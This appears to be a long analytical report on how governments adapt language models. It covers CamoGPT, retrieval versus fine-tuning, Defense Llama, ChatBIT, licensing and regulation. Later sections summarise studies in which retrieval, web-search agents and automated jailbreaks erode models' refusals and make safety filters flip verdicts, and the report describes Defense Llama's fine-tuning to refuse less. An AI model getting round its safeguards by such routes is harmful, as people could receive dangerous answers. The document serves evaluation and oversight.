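Immigration and Customs Enforcement, HSI's parent agency, also avoids retraining in a system it bought from Palantir to sort tips from the public, in operation since May 2025. According to DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in the department's public inventory, the system uses commercial models with no additional training on agency data. The model writes a short summary of each tip and recommends a category from a fixed list. It can pick the wrong category, but the software's configuration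 is meant to stop it from inventing one. This system is separate from the 2024 pilot, so its use of commercial models doesn't show that HSI gave up on open ones.

### CamoGPT

The Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center built CamoGPT as a chat application around other organisations' models. "Our team does not train LLMs," Aidan Doyle, one of its data engineers, told Comanse. In early 2025, CamoGPT ran Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, according to WIRED's *The US Army Is Using ‘CamoGPT’ to Purge DEI From Training Materials*. The centre's Eric Schmitz called the model "expendable", since the team could replace it whenever a better one came out.

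Users add knowledge by uploading files. The U.S. Marine Corps' *COMMUNICATING THE AVAILABILITY OF AUTHORIZED NIPR AND SIPR LLM CAPABILITIES* (2024) lists retrieval as a feature and warns that the output can be "entirely incorrect". According to a product page at Tradewind AI, users can also group documents into collections and share them in workspaces with people they invite.

Retrieval can miss relevant passages when a task requires finding all of them, as one use of CamoGPT illustrates. In 2025, the Army's training command used it to look for references to diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in policies and publications, to remove them from training materials under an executive order. Doyle would not discuss how the command did this, but said he would put the documents in a collection and ask questions about them. "We're competing with 'control+F'," he told WIRED. Control+F finds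 every occurrence of an exact word. Retrieval can find passages on a subject even when the wording differs, but it usually passes only the closest few to the model. If 300 passages are relevant and the system returns 10, the answer will leave out 290, and the user may not notice. A complete review requires running the model over every document.

CamoGPT had 75,000 users by August 2025. In January 2026, an Army spokesperson said the service would keep it but had returned it to research and development, where the Army uses it to test AI agents, among other things (DefenseScoop's *Army’s CamoGPT won’t be phased out as Pentagon embraces more commercial genAI* (2026)). For everyday work, soldiers now have the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace, a contractor's platform that offers both commercial and open models, and GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models. Task & Purpose reports that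 Army doctrine writers started with CamoGPT because no other tool had access to controlled unclassified information, and that they now use commercial tools.

The centre has also become involved in fine-tuning. Doyle had told Comanse that an Army-specific model would be much better at recognising acronyms and giving advice based on doctrine. In August 2026, the centre and the company EdgeRunner AI announced EdgeRunner-Camo, an open-weight model fine-tuned on Army data, including data from CamoGPT. Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate* reports the company's claim that the model cut error rates by up to 37% on six new Army benchmarks, which the two partners created themselves. The 37% figure is the best of the six results.

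### Updates, citations and cost

Easy updating is a clear advantage of retrieval. *KARLA* (2026), which describes a way to pull facts from a structured database while a model writes, reports that facts can be updated at virtually no cost. A fine-tuned model must be trained and tested again, and retraining does not reliably remove the old information. In Air University's *Trustworthy Integration of Large Language Models*, Air Force captain Jonathan Nicholson prefers retrieval for this reason, but he would pause wide deployment of all language models until research solves their cost, data and security problems.

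Retrieval also makes it easier to change models. If the CamoGPT team replaces Llama, its users can keep their document collections. A LoRA adapter works only with the model it was trained on, so an agency that wants a newer model has to repeat the fine-tuning.

A retrieval system can record which passages it placed in the prompt and link the answer to them. *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom* (2025) describes a search tool for investigative journalists that runs small models locally and links every claim to its source documents, which is close to what HSI would need. A fine-tuned model can also write a citation, but it generates the citation the same way it generates the rest of the answer, so the cited document may not exist. This is a serious drawback for intelligence work because the US directive on analytic standards requires analysts to make their conclusions traceable to sources.

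Retrieval takes less work and computing to set up than fine-tuning, but it can require more computing for each question. TRAC used about three days of computing for TRACLM version 3, and even with LoRA, someone has to prepare the data and test the result. Retrieval avoids the training but adds text to every prompt, which takes more time and memory to process. Four passages of 1,000 tokens each would nearly fill the 4,096 tokens that Llama 2 can handle at once. A fine-tuned model can answer from the question alone, which helps an office with many users and little hardware.

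An agency can also combine the two methods, using fine-tuning for vocabulary and format and retrieval for facts that change. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) cites earlier work in which the combination did better than either method alone. However, a Bloomberg experiment found that retrieval can lead to more harmful answers.

### Access control and leakage

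Retrieval allows an agency to restrict access document by document. Suppose an investigations office holds 10,000 reports and one analyst may read 6,000 of them. The software can check the analyst's permissions and search only those 6,000. The other 4,000 never enter the prompt, so the model cannot repeat them. When the analyst changes teams, an administrator updates the permissions and the next search uses the new ones. This works only if the index carries the same permissions as the original files. Shared workspaces are a particular risk because someone who uploads a restricted file may share it with a colleague who could not open the original.

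Weights have no such permissions. If the office fine-tunes one model on all 10,000 reports, every user gets answers from a model trained on all of them. Language models can reproduce training text word for word, especially text that appears many times, so an informant's name could turn up in an answer to someone with no right to see it. Training the model to refuse questions about restricted cases does not replace access control, because a jailbreak may get around the refusal. The office could train a separate LoRA adapter for each group of users with the same permissions, but it would then have to maintain and test all of them.

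Deletion is also harder after fine-tuning. If a court seals one of the reports, an administrator working with retrieval can delete the file, its index entries, and any saved answers that quote it. In a fine-tuned model, nobody can identify which weights hold the informant's name. The dependable remedy is to fine-tune the original weights again without the report. If someone has already copied the fine-tuned weights, the office cannot recall the copy.

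EdgeRunner-Camo raises this problem because its training data came partly from CamoGPT, which is built on retrieval. EdgeRunner says that when it handled controlled unclassified information, it trained in environments approved for that information. This protects the data during training, but some of it may be recoverable from the finished weights. The Army therefore has reason to protect the weights as carefully as the most sensitive text used to train them. It is unclear from the announcement whether the CamoGPT data included users' files or conversations.

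Permissions do not solve the problem of classification by compilation, which Ruiz and Sell raised about TRACLM. Retrieval may make it worse, since it is designed to bring related passages together. An analyst may be allowed to read each of four passages even though the answer that combines them is classified.

### A question about a superseded regulation

Suppose an Army regulation from 2021 tells units to count their night-vision goggles every three months, and a new edition in March 2026 changes this to every month. In June, a supply sergeant asks how often to count them.

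A model fine-tuned in 2024 on the old edition answers "every three months", with no sign that the rule is out of date. Retraining it on the new edition may help, but the model may keep repeating the old rule because its training data also included pamphlets, exam questions and local guides that state it.

A retrieval system finds the paragraph in the new edition, answers "every month" and cites the paragraph with its date.

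Suppose the agency added the new edition to the index without removing the old one. The old edition uses the sergeant's term, "night-vision goggles", while the new one uses "image-intensifying devices". The system ranks passages by how close they are to the question and sends the top four to the model. The old paragraph ranks first, followed by three guides that repeat it. The new paragraph ranks fifth, so the model doesn't receive it. The model answers "every three months" and cites a real paragraph from the old edition. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes the same failure in general terms, in which the search returns the wrong passage and the model quotes it accurately. The citation makes the mistake more convincing, although a careful sergeant could still notice the date.

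To prevent this, the agency can label every document, including the guides, with the dates it was in force and filter out superseded ones before the search. It can't just delete the old edition, because an officer investigating goggles that went missing in January 2026 needs the rule that applied then. Even with the right paragraph in the prompt, the model might give the old rule it learned in training.

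### Accuracy on new facts

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, compared the methods on versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. To test facts that the models could not already know, they split Wikipedia descriptions of events in 2024 into 200-token passages. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote two multiple-choice questions per passage, more than 10,000 in total. Each question requires the model to combine several facts and has four options, so guessing would score 25%.

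The researchers tested each model unchanged, with retrieval, after continued pretraining on the event articles, and after fine-tuning on questions and answers. For retrieval, the software found 20 candidate passages, a second model reranked them, and the best four went into the prompt. Both kinds of training used LoRA. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Unchanged | Continued pretraining | Retrieval | Fine-tuning on questions |
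|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.6 | 32.0 | 65.4 | 81.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.8 | 32.9 | 67.2 | 83.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned | 32.6 | 39.2 | 75.3 | 88.4 |

Retrieval more than doubled accuracy, while continued pretraining added only 4 to 7 points. On a set of science questions, retrieval added 24 to 36 points and continued pretraining added at most about two.

Fine-tuning on questions scored highest, but the test gave it an advantage. DeepSeek-R1 generated the training questions and GPT-4 the test questions, but both used the same passages, so the model had already been trained on much the same facts. An agency's staff will ask about many things that no training question covered. Yang and colleagues also gave the fine-tuned model an output layer that picks one of the options, which suits a multiple-choice test but not someone who needs a written answer about a regulation.

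The test may also have understated the benefit of continued pretraining. Yang and colleagues divided the articles into chunks of 1,000 tokens, but their general training settings cut off every sequence at 300 tokens. If that limit applied here, the model was not trained on the last 700 tokens of a full-length chunk. Still, the gain is about as small as the one Park and colleagues found in their military study.

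Even the best model with retrieval got about a quarter of the questions on 2024 events wrong. A newer model would probably misread fewer passages, but it would not help when the search fails to find the right one.

### Fabricated answers

Multiple-choice tests can't measure how often a model makes things up, because it has to choose one of the options. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on questions and answers, varying the share of answers it did not already know. The model learned unfamiliar facts more slowly than familiar ones. As it learned the unfamiliar ones, it became more likely to give wrong answers that conflicted with what it had known before. An agency that fine-tunes a model to teach it new facts may therefore make it less reliable on old ones.

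*The Future of Facts* (2026) reviews several studies with similar results, along with evidence that fine-tuning may mainly teach a model to recall facts it learned in pretraining. A model can also learn a fact through fine-tuning in only one direction. A model trained on the statement that Colonel Reyes heads the permit office may be able to say what Reyes does, but not who heads the permit office.

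Retrieval reduces fabrication but does not eliminate it. In 2024, *Hallucination-Free?*, by Magesh and colleagues, tested commercial research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 legal questions. The tools search legal databases before they answer, yet they fabricated answers between 17% and 33% of the time. The paper counted an answer as fabricated if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support it. A lawyer who checked only that the cited case existed would have missed the second type of error.

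## Defense Llama and ChatBIT: licences and legal responsibility

In early November 2024, two military adaptations of Meta's Llama models became public. Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from military institutes, had fine-tuned an early Llama model to build an intelligence tool called ChatBIT. Three days later, the American contractor Scale AI announced Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned for US national security users. Meta supported Defense Llama and called any use of its models by China's military unauthorised, but its licence did not prevent either project.

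### Defense Llama

Scale AI wanted a model that refused fewer requests. Dan Tadross, its head of federal delivery, said in DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* that commercial models declined questions about warfare planning even on secure networks restricted to approved officials. An officer running an exercise might get the reply "seek a diplomatic solution".

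Scale AI first fine-tuned Llama 3 on military doctrine, international humanitarian law, and policies that match the Pentagon's rules for armed conflict and its ethical principles for AI. It then used reinforcement learning from human feedback to change the model's tone, with examples based on the intelligence community's style guides. Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) lists planning operations and understanding an adversary's vulnerabilities among the intended uses. The model runs only inside Donovan, the company's platform for government customers.

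The announcement does not state the model's size, the amount of training data, or whether Scale AI started from the base or the chat version of Llama 3. If Scale AI started from the chat version, it set out to remove part of Meta's safety training and may have removed more than it intended. Tadross named warfare, drug use and human trafficking among the subjects that commercial models avoid. A military planner needs answers about warfare, but that need does not justify helping a user traffic people.

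The announcement also contains no test results. According to Maginative's *Scale AI and Meta Introduce Defense Llama*, the company reported using defence benchmarks to test the model's knowledge of military terms and protocols. Such tests would not show which of the original model's refusals remained after fine-tuning.

Tadross demonstrated Defense Llama for DefenseScoop alongside an unnamed commercial model. He asked both what tactics Iran had used against coalition forces. The commercial model refused, although the press has covered the subject widely, while Defense Llama answered in several paragraphs. He also asked which munition to use against a hardened structure near a civilian facility. The commercial model declined, and Defense Llama listed factors to weigh, including the distance to civilians. The vendor chose both questions, so the demonstration shows only that Defense Llama will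 answer some questions that another model refuses.

### The advertised answer

Scale AI's website showed a similar exchange. A user asked which guided bombs an F-35B could use to destroy a reinforced concrete building while minimising collateral damage, and the model suggested three. The Intercept (2024) showed the exchange to munitions and targeting specialists, who called the answer useless. Trevor Ball, a former Army bomb disposal technician, found technical errors in it, including a type of 500-pound bomb that the US does not have. He added that nobody could give sensible advice knowing only that the building was made of concrete. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, objected that the choice of bomb is only one of many factors in protecting civilians.

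Scale AI replied that the image was never meant to represent the deployed model, only to show that a customised model can respond to military questions. It called the contrary claim "ridiculous" and added the caption "for demo purposes only".

The reply is reasonable about the deployed model, since an invented advertisement is poor evidence of what the software produces. But the criticism identifies a risk in training a model to refuse less. An officer who gets a refusal knows that the question has not been answered. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, director of the consultancy Armament Research Services, pointed out that a user without munitions training would be less likely to question wrong technical data. A test that counted only refusals would score the advertised answer as a success.

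### ChatBIT

The ChatBIT team came from the Beijing Institute of Technology, Minzu University and two institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) write in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* that existing models fabricate too much to be used directly on open-source intelligence (intelligence drawn from public material). They collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on them to answer military questions.

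Accounts differ on which Llama model ChatBIT was built on. Pomfret and Pang (2024) identify it as Llama 2 13B in their Reuters report, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, and date its release to February 2023, but Llama 2 came out that July. In the ChatBIT paper's abstract, the model is LLaMA-13B, which belongs to the first Llama family and fits the February date. Meta released that family only as base models. If the abstract is right, ChatBIT, like TRACLM, was built on a model that had no safety training for fine-tuning to remove.

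Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general chat model tuned from the same LLaMA-13B. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on BLEU and between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on three versions of ROUGE. These metrics count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "The laboratory's headquarters are in Adelphi, Maryland", a wrong answer that replaces Adelphi with Aberdeen shares six of the seven words, while the correct answer "It is based in Adelphi" shares two. A model tuned on dialogues in the same style as the reference answers would gain points for its phrasing alone. The scores therefore only weakly support the researchers' conclusion that ChatBIT is more accurate and reliable.

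The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* describes two examples from the paper. ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory, which Vicuna got wrong, and explained a Chinese measure of weapons effectiveness more fully. The researchers took such results as a sign that the model was ready for use. Two examples picked by the model's developers can't establish that, and the abstract mentions no test of refusals or harmful output.

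Meta played down the project. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research there, told Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. Her comparison was between fine-tuning data and pretraining data. For fine-tuning, 100,000 records is an ordinary amount, since Meta's own team began turning Llama 2 into a chat model with 27,540 examples.

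It is unclear whether the PLA ever used ChatBIT. Its developers planned to explore strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions next. In *Artificial Eyes*, a report for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) judged that the PLA had very likely moved quickly to adopt models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025. The PLA therefore needs Llama less now.

### What Meta's terms allow

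Meta's *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT*, which covered the first Llama models, barred commercial use, surveillance and "military purposes". With Llama 2, Meta let most businesses use the models but kept a list of forbidden uses. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits activities that risk death or bodily harm, including "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage".

On 4 November 2024, Meta announced an exception allowing US defence and national security agencies, and contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Scale AI, to use Llama (Clegg, 2024, *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*). The company later extended the exception to Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union, according to Meta's *Strengthening US National Security by Making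 Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025).

The policy for Llama 3 still contained the military clause in August 2026, so these users rely on permission that Meta gave outside the published text. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta invites government agencies to write in if the policy prohibits their use, and promises to consider each request. Such a private arrangement would explain how Scale AI could tune Llama 3 for military work, and have it running on classified networks, by the day of the announcement. A defence ministry not on Meta's list, such as Brazil's, would have to ask for permission. An agency on the list would be wise to get its permission in writing, because Meta could withdraw a blog post more easily than a licence.

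The policy also affects civilian agencies, because it forbids using Llama to operate critical infrastructure. Meta gives the example of an electricity company that wants help managing a city's grid. A water authority could presumably use Llama to draft its annual report but not to run its pumps.

Newer models may come with fewer conditions. Meta released the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer under the Apache 2.0 licence in August 2026, as Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) records. This licence, which also covers Mistral 7B, places no limits on the purpose of use.

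### Why a licence cannot stop someone who holds the weights

A company that hosts a model can read requests, refuse them and close accounts. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of this. The software that runs the weights does not check who the user is or what the work is for.

To enforce the licence, Meta would first have to learn of a breach and identify who was responsible. It could then end the agreement, which obliges the user to delete the model. If the user didn't, Meta could sue. Under the licence text that CrowdStrike reproduces for one of its products, disputes go to the California courts. Scale AI has offices, contracts and a reputation in the US, so it has good reason to comply. A California judgment would have little effect on a military institute in Beijing, and nobody could confirm that the institute had deleted every copy.

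ChatBIT's makers published their work in June 2024, and it drew wide attention only when Reuters reported it in November. If they had published nothing, their use of Llama might never have come to light. The licence may not have bound them anyway. Meta gave the first Llama weights only to researchers who applied, but somebody posted the files online within about a week, and anyone could then download them without agreeing to a licence.

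Some American politicians concluded that the weights should not be public at all. CNAS's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024) quotes Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, who wanted a bill that could have effectively prohibited American developers from releasing them. Such a law could keep future models from spreading, but it would also deny them to every legitimate user described so far, and it would not recall models already released.

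### Who answers for an altered model

Meta supplies Llama "as is" and disclaims liability for what people do with it. The party that fine-tunes the model chooses the data and the tests, and is usually the only one that could have noticed that the model had stopped refusing requests it used to refuse. The agency that uses the model decides which tasks to give it. Scale AI fine-tuned Defense Llama for military customers, and its contract with each customer should settle who tests the model and who repairs it. The state and its commanders remain responsible for an airstrike under the law of armed conflict, whatever software they used.

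An agency that tunes a model itself, as TRAC did, has no vendor to share the blame. It has to do its own testing, which the law only sometimes requires.

### US federal rules

Two memos that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025 govern how civilian agencies use and buy AI. The strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, which the National Law Review describes as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. Agencies must test such AI before deploying it, document an impact assessment, monitor performance and give people a meaningful chance to intervene, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. Agencies had a year to comply, so the duties have applied since April 2026.

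These rules apply to the use of a system rather than to changes in its weights. An agency that fine-tunes a chat model to help decide disability claims must test the system before deployment, which in practice means testing the tuned model. If the agency tunes the model again a year later, it must still monitor performance, but no rule lists fine-tuning as a trigger for a new safety test. The rules also don't specify a test of refusals or harmful output. A chatbot that answers staff questions about regulations would often fall outside the high-impact category.

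A third memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), covers the purchase of language models. In it, OMB told agencies to add terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality to their contracts by March 2026, and to give users a way to report violations. The memo addresses political bias, so a model can meet these terms and still give dangerous instructions.

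These rules mostly do not apply to Defense Llama. The April memos exclude national security systems, a legal category that includes classified networks, and leave them to separate defence and intelligence policies. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also requires civilian agencies to list their AI uses in an inventory, even when a contractor built the system. Defence and intelligence agencies are exempt, which is one reason the public knows more about the Homeland Security pilots than about Defense Llama's customers.

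### The European threshold

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks. Someone who modifies such a model also becomes a provider only if the modification changes it significantly, according to guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

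If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, a fixed number replaces it. This number is a third of 10²⁵ calculations for the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

Hardly any government project comes close to using a third of the original model's training compute. For a model of a given size, the compute needed for full training grows roughly in line with the number of tokens. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, so a third would be about 670 billion. In the main training stage of TRACLM version 2, TRAC ran five times through about 90 million tokens. That makes 450 million in total, or roughly 1/1,500 of the 670 billion.

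A modifier who stays below the threshold has no duties under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. One who exceeds it becomes a provider. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the new provider's duties cover only the modification and are mainly documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Only the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it and test it against deliberate attacks. The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems depend on how a system is used, and once they take effect, a substantial modification can require a new assessment.

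Computing power is a convenient measure because a modifier can calculate it in advance, and a high threshold spares thousands of small projects from paperwork meant for large developers. But it is a poor guide to whether a modification weakens a model's refusals, since even a small LoRA adapter can do so.

The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies them. A European counterpart of Defense Llama would therefore be exempt as long as only military, defence or national security users had it. Ordinary police and immigration work is not exempt, so a European agency that built a tool like the one at Homeland Security Investigations would have to follow the Act.

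## The Bloomberg experiment: retrieval and unsafe answers

Retrieval can make a model give more harmful answers, even though it leaves the weights unchanged and even when nobody has put anything dangerous in the documents. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, a study done at Bloomberg, the financial data and news company, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked eleven chat models the same harmful questions with and without passages from Wikipedia. With retrieval, the harmful-response rate of Llama 3 8B rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, or from about 17 to about 510 of 5,592 answers. Two versions of Mistral 7B Instruct started higher, at 8.7% and 20.5%, and rose to about 22% and 37%.

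### The test and its results

The team took its questions from nine existing test sets and asked them directly, without jailbreaks. The document collection was the English Wikipedia of June 2024, split into about 20 million passages. To search it, the team used BM25, a long-established method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. The top five passages went into the prompt with an instruction to answer using only those documents. Without retrieval, the instruction was to use only the model's own knowledge. A judge model, Meta's Llama Guard 2, labelled each answer safe or unsafe. These are the percentages it labelled unsafe:

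| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.3 | 8.8 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.3 | 9.2 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 1.8 | 8.4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 8.7 | 22.0 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 20.5 | 37.1 |
| Zephyr 7B | 38.5 | 38.8 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 3.5 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 12.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 1.0 |

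The paper gives the overall rate with retrieval as a number only for Llama 3 8B. The other figures in the last column are approximate because they are averages of the paper's separate rates for safe and unsafe documents, weighted by how often each type occurred.

Eight of the eleven models became clearly less safe with retrieval. Of the other three, Zephyr already gave many unsafe answers without it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of unsafe answers stayed close to zero, and Gemma's fell slightly. In some cases, the choice of model mattered more than retrieval. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 without documents gave more than twice as many unsafe answers as any of the Llama models with documents. Allowing the models to use their own knowledge as well as the documents made almost no difference.

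### Three possible causes

An and colleagues first looked at how safe each model was without retrieval. Models that gave few unsafe answers without it mostly gave few with it, and many of the questions that drew unsafe answers before still did so afterwards. They conclude that the safest model without retrieval will probably be the safest with it. Llama 2 is a partial exception. Its 7B and 70B versions were almost equally safe without retrieval, but with it the smaller one gave nearly three times as many unsafe answers, a difference an agency would have missed if it had tested the models only without retrieval.

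The second possible cause was harmful material in the documents. Llama Guard 2 and Llama 3 70B checked the retrieved documents, and the team reviewed by hand those that both models flagged. Only 5.3% of the sets of five documents contained a harmful answer to the question. Most of these concerned malware, since an encyclopedia article on a famous virus may explain how it worked. Llama 3 8B answered unsafely 31.5% of the time when it received a set with a harmful answer. With safe sets, it did so 7.9% of the time, about 26 times the rate with no documents. Because safe sets were far more common, they accounted for 82% of the model's unsafe answers.

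Some of those "safe" sets were probably mislabelled, since the team counted a document as unsafe only if both judges agreed. But mislabelling is unlikely to explain the whole effect. For it to do so, about a quarter of the sets labelled safe would have to be unsafe, more than four times as many as the judges found. This assumes that Llama 3 8B answered unsafely 31.5% of the time with truly unsafe sets and 0.3% of the time with truly safe ones.

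The team read a sample of unsafe answers that followed safe documents and saw two patterns. In one, the model turned harmless information to a harmful purpose. For example, it used a passage about police following cars with GPS trackers to give advice on using GPS to escape a pursuit. In the other, the model added harmful details from its own training, despite the instruction to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that a request to summarise sources looks so unlike the requests in safety training that the model no longer treats the subject as dangerous. This is a hypothesis, since they did not examine the models' internal workings. A single document noticeably changed the models' behaviour, and more documents generally made it worse.

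The third possible cause was skill at using documents. The team gave each model 445 harmless questions with passages containing the answers. Gemma 7B answered only 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%, often because it failed to find the answer in the passages. The other models got between 64% and 78% right and refused less than 5%. Gemma's low rate of unsafe answers with retrieval is therefore probably due more to its poor use of documents than to an ability to recognise unsafe questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had both the highest accuracy and the lowest rate of unsafe answers, so a model can be good at using documents without becoming unsafe.

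The team also replaced the relevant passages with random ones. A model that relied entirely on its documents should then get nothing right, but Phi-3 Medium still answered 28.8% correctly from memory, compared with 0.3% for Llama 3 8B. Llama 3 8B almost never used its memory when the passages were irrelevant, but sometimes did when they were relevant and the question was harmful. Relevant passages may lead it to start an answer, which it then fills out from memory.

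### Changes in the kinds of harm

An and colleagues sorted the questions into 16 categories, based mainly on OpenAI's usage policy. Without retrieval, Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers in seven categories, most often in unauthorised legal practice, malware and tailored financial advice. With retrieval, it gave them in all 16, including previously safe ones such as misinformation, adult content and political campaigning. The same passages changed the distribution of unsafe answers across categories differently in different models, so the documents alone can't explain the changes.

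Several of these categories cover things a company may not want its chatbot to do, rather than serious dangers. A benefits office's chatbot that explains a statute could count as practising law without authorisation. An and colleagues acknowledge that legal answers may be acceptable when the document collection consists of statutes. An agency would need to look at each category separately before treating a 9% rate as a 9% chance of something dangerous.

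### Jailbreaks under retrieval

The team also tried two automated jailbreak methods on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3. Both methods search for text that makes the model comply when added to a harmful question. For each model, the team chose 50 questions that the model refused both with and without retrieval. The jailbreaks developed on Llama without retrieval worked well in that setting, but most failed once the prompt contained retrieved passages. The gap was smaller for Mistral. Developing the jailbreaks with retrieved passages in the prompt made them more effective, but some of the gain disappeared in realistic use because the added text changed which passages the system retrieved.

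Retrieval does not protect a model against jailbreaks, because an attacker can develop a jailbreak for the complete system, and many harmful questions get unsafe answers under retrieval without one. Jailbreak tests on a model without retrieval are therefore a poor guide to the system an agency will run.

### The prompt and the judge

Both of the Bloomberg team's retrieval prompts told the model to answer the question, and neither mentioned safety or the option of refusing. A government system would normally have a longer set of standing instructions, which might prevent some of the harm. The comparison also changed both the documents and the instruction to use them, so it cannot separate their effects.

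Judge errors add uncertainty. Llama Guard 2 disagreed with another judge model on 15% of answers, which is more than the entire unsafe rate for Llama 3 8B. Using the same judge in both settings doesn't fully solve this, because the judge had more chances to be wrong with retrieval. The Llama models mostly refused without retrieval, and refusals are easy to label, but with retrieval the judge had to assess many more full answers. The exact size of the increase is therefore uncertain, though its direction is fairly secure, because a jump from 0.3% to 9.2% must include many refusals that turned into answers.

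The retrieved passages could not have affected the judge's verdicts directly, because the judge was given only the question and the answer. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested judges that were also given passages. It used five models as safety filters and added harmless Wikipedia passages to harmful questions. On average, the filters changed their verdict on 10.9% of the questions and 8.4% of the answers, and most of the changes that could be checked were from right to wrong. An agency that uses a safety filter with a retrieval system would do better to give the filter the question and answer without the documents.

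### Agents with wider search access

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested language models first alone, then as agents that could search Wikipedia, and then as agents that could search the web. An agent here is a model that decides whether to search and what to search for. They also tested versions of the open-weight models that had been modified to remove their tendency to refuse. The table shows refusal rates, in percent, on one of their two sets of harmful requests. The web columns cover one of the two web agents they built.

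| Model | Alone | Wikipedia | Web | Web with safety prompt | Alone, refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82 | 65 | 62 | 79 | 58 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 86 | 57 | 57 | 55 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90 | 62 | 67 | 65 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88 | 63 | 61 | 79 | 24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75 | 68 | 57 | 73 | – |

Most of the fall came with access to Wikipedia. Moving from Wikipedia to the web made a clear difference only for GPT-4o-mini, and even that was about as large as the margin of error. Yu and colleagues write that agents often behave less safely than models with their refusals removed. That claim fits their tests of social bias better than it fits this set, where every agent in the table still refused more often than the same model with its refusals removed.

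The safety prompt instructed the agent to consider ethical and legal problems before searching and to check its answer afterwards. It restored most of Llama's refusals but had no effect on Mistral's, so an agency would need to test such an instruction on its own model before relying on it.

Refusals also fell more sharply than safety scores. A judge scored the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the safest, and Llama's average on these requests fell from 4.71 to 4.18 with web access. Many of the requests it stopped refusing must therefore have received fairly harmless answers.

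Fine-tuning can add to the effect. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) found that search agents gave up to twice as many harmful answers as the same models without search, and up to three times as many after fine-tuning that rewarded only correct answers. When the researchers also rewarded safe searches and safe, helpful answers, a 7-billion-parameter agent gave over 90% fewer harmful answers and remained about as accurate.

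### Which documents matter

Yu and colleagues found that one retrieved document had nearly as much effect as ten, and that more accurate searches did not make the answers less safe. They concluded that the presence of retrieved text matters more than its content. Two studies from 2026 suggest that this conclusion is too strong.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, removed the search step and chose the documents themselves. They put 346 harmful questions to five open-weight models in four conditions: with no documents, with Wikipedia articles that included the answer, with articles on the same subject that lacked it, and with random harmless articles. These are the percentages of questions to which the models gave the correct, and therefore potentially harmful, answer:

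| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same subject | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |

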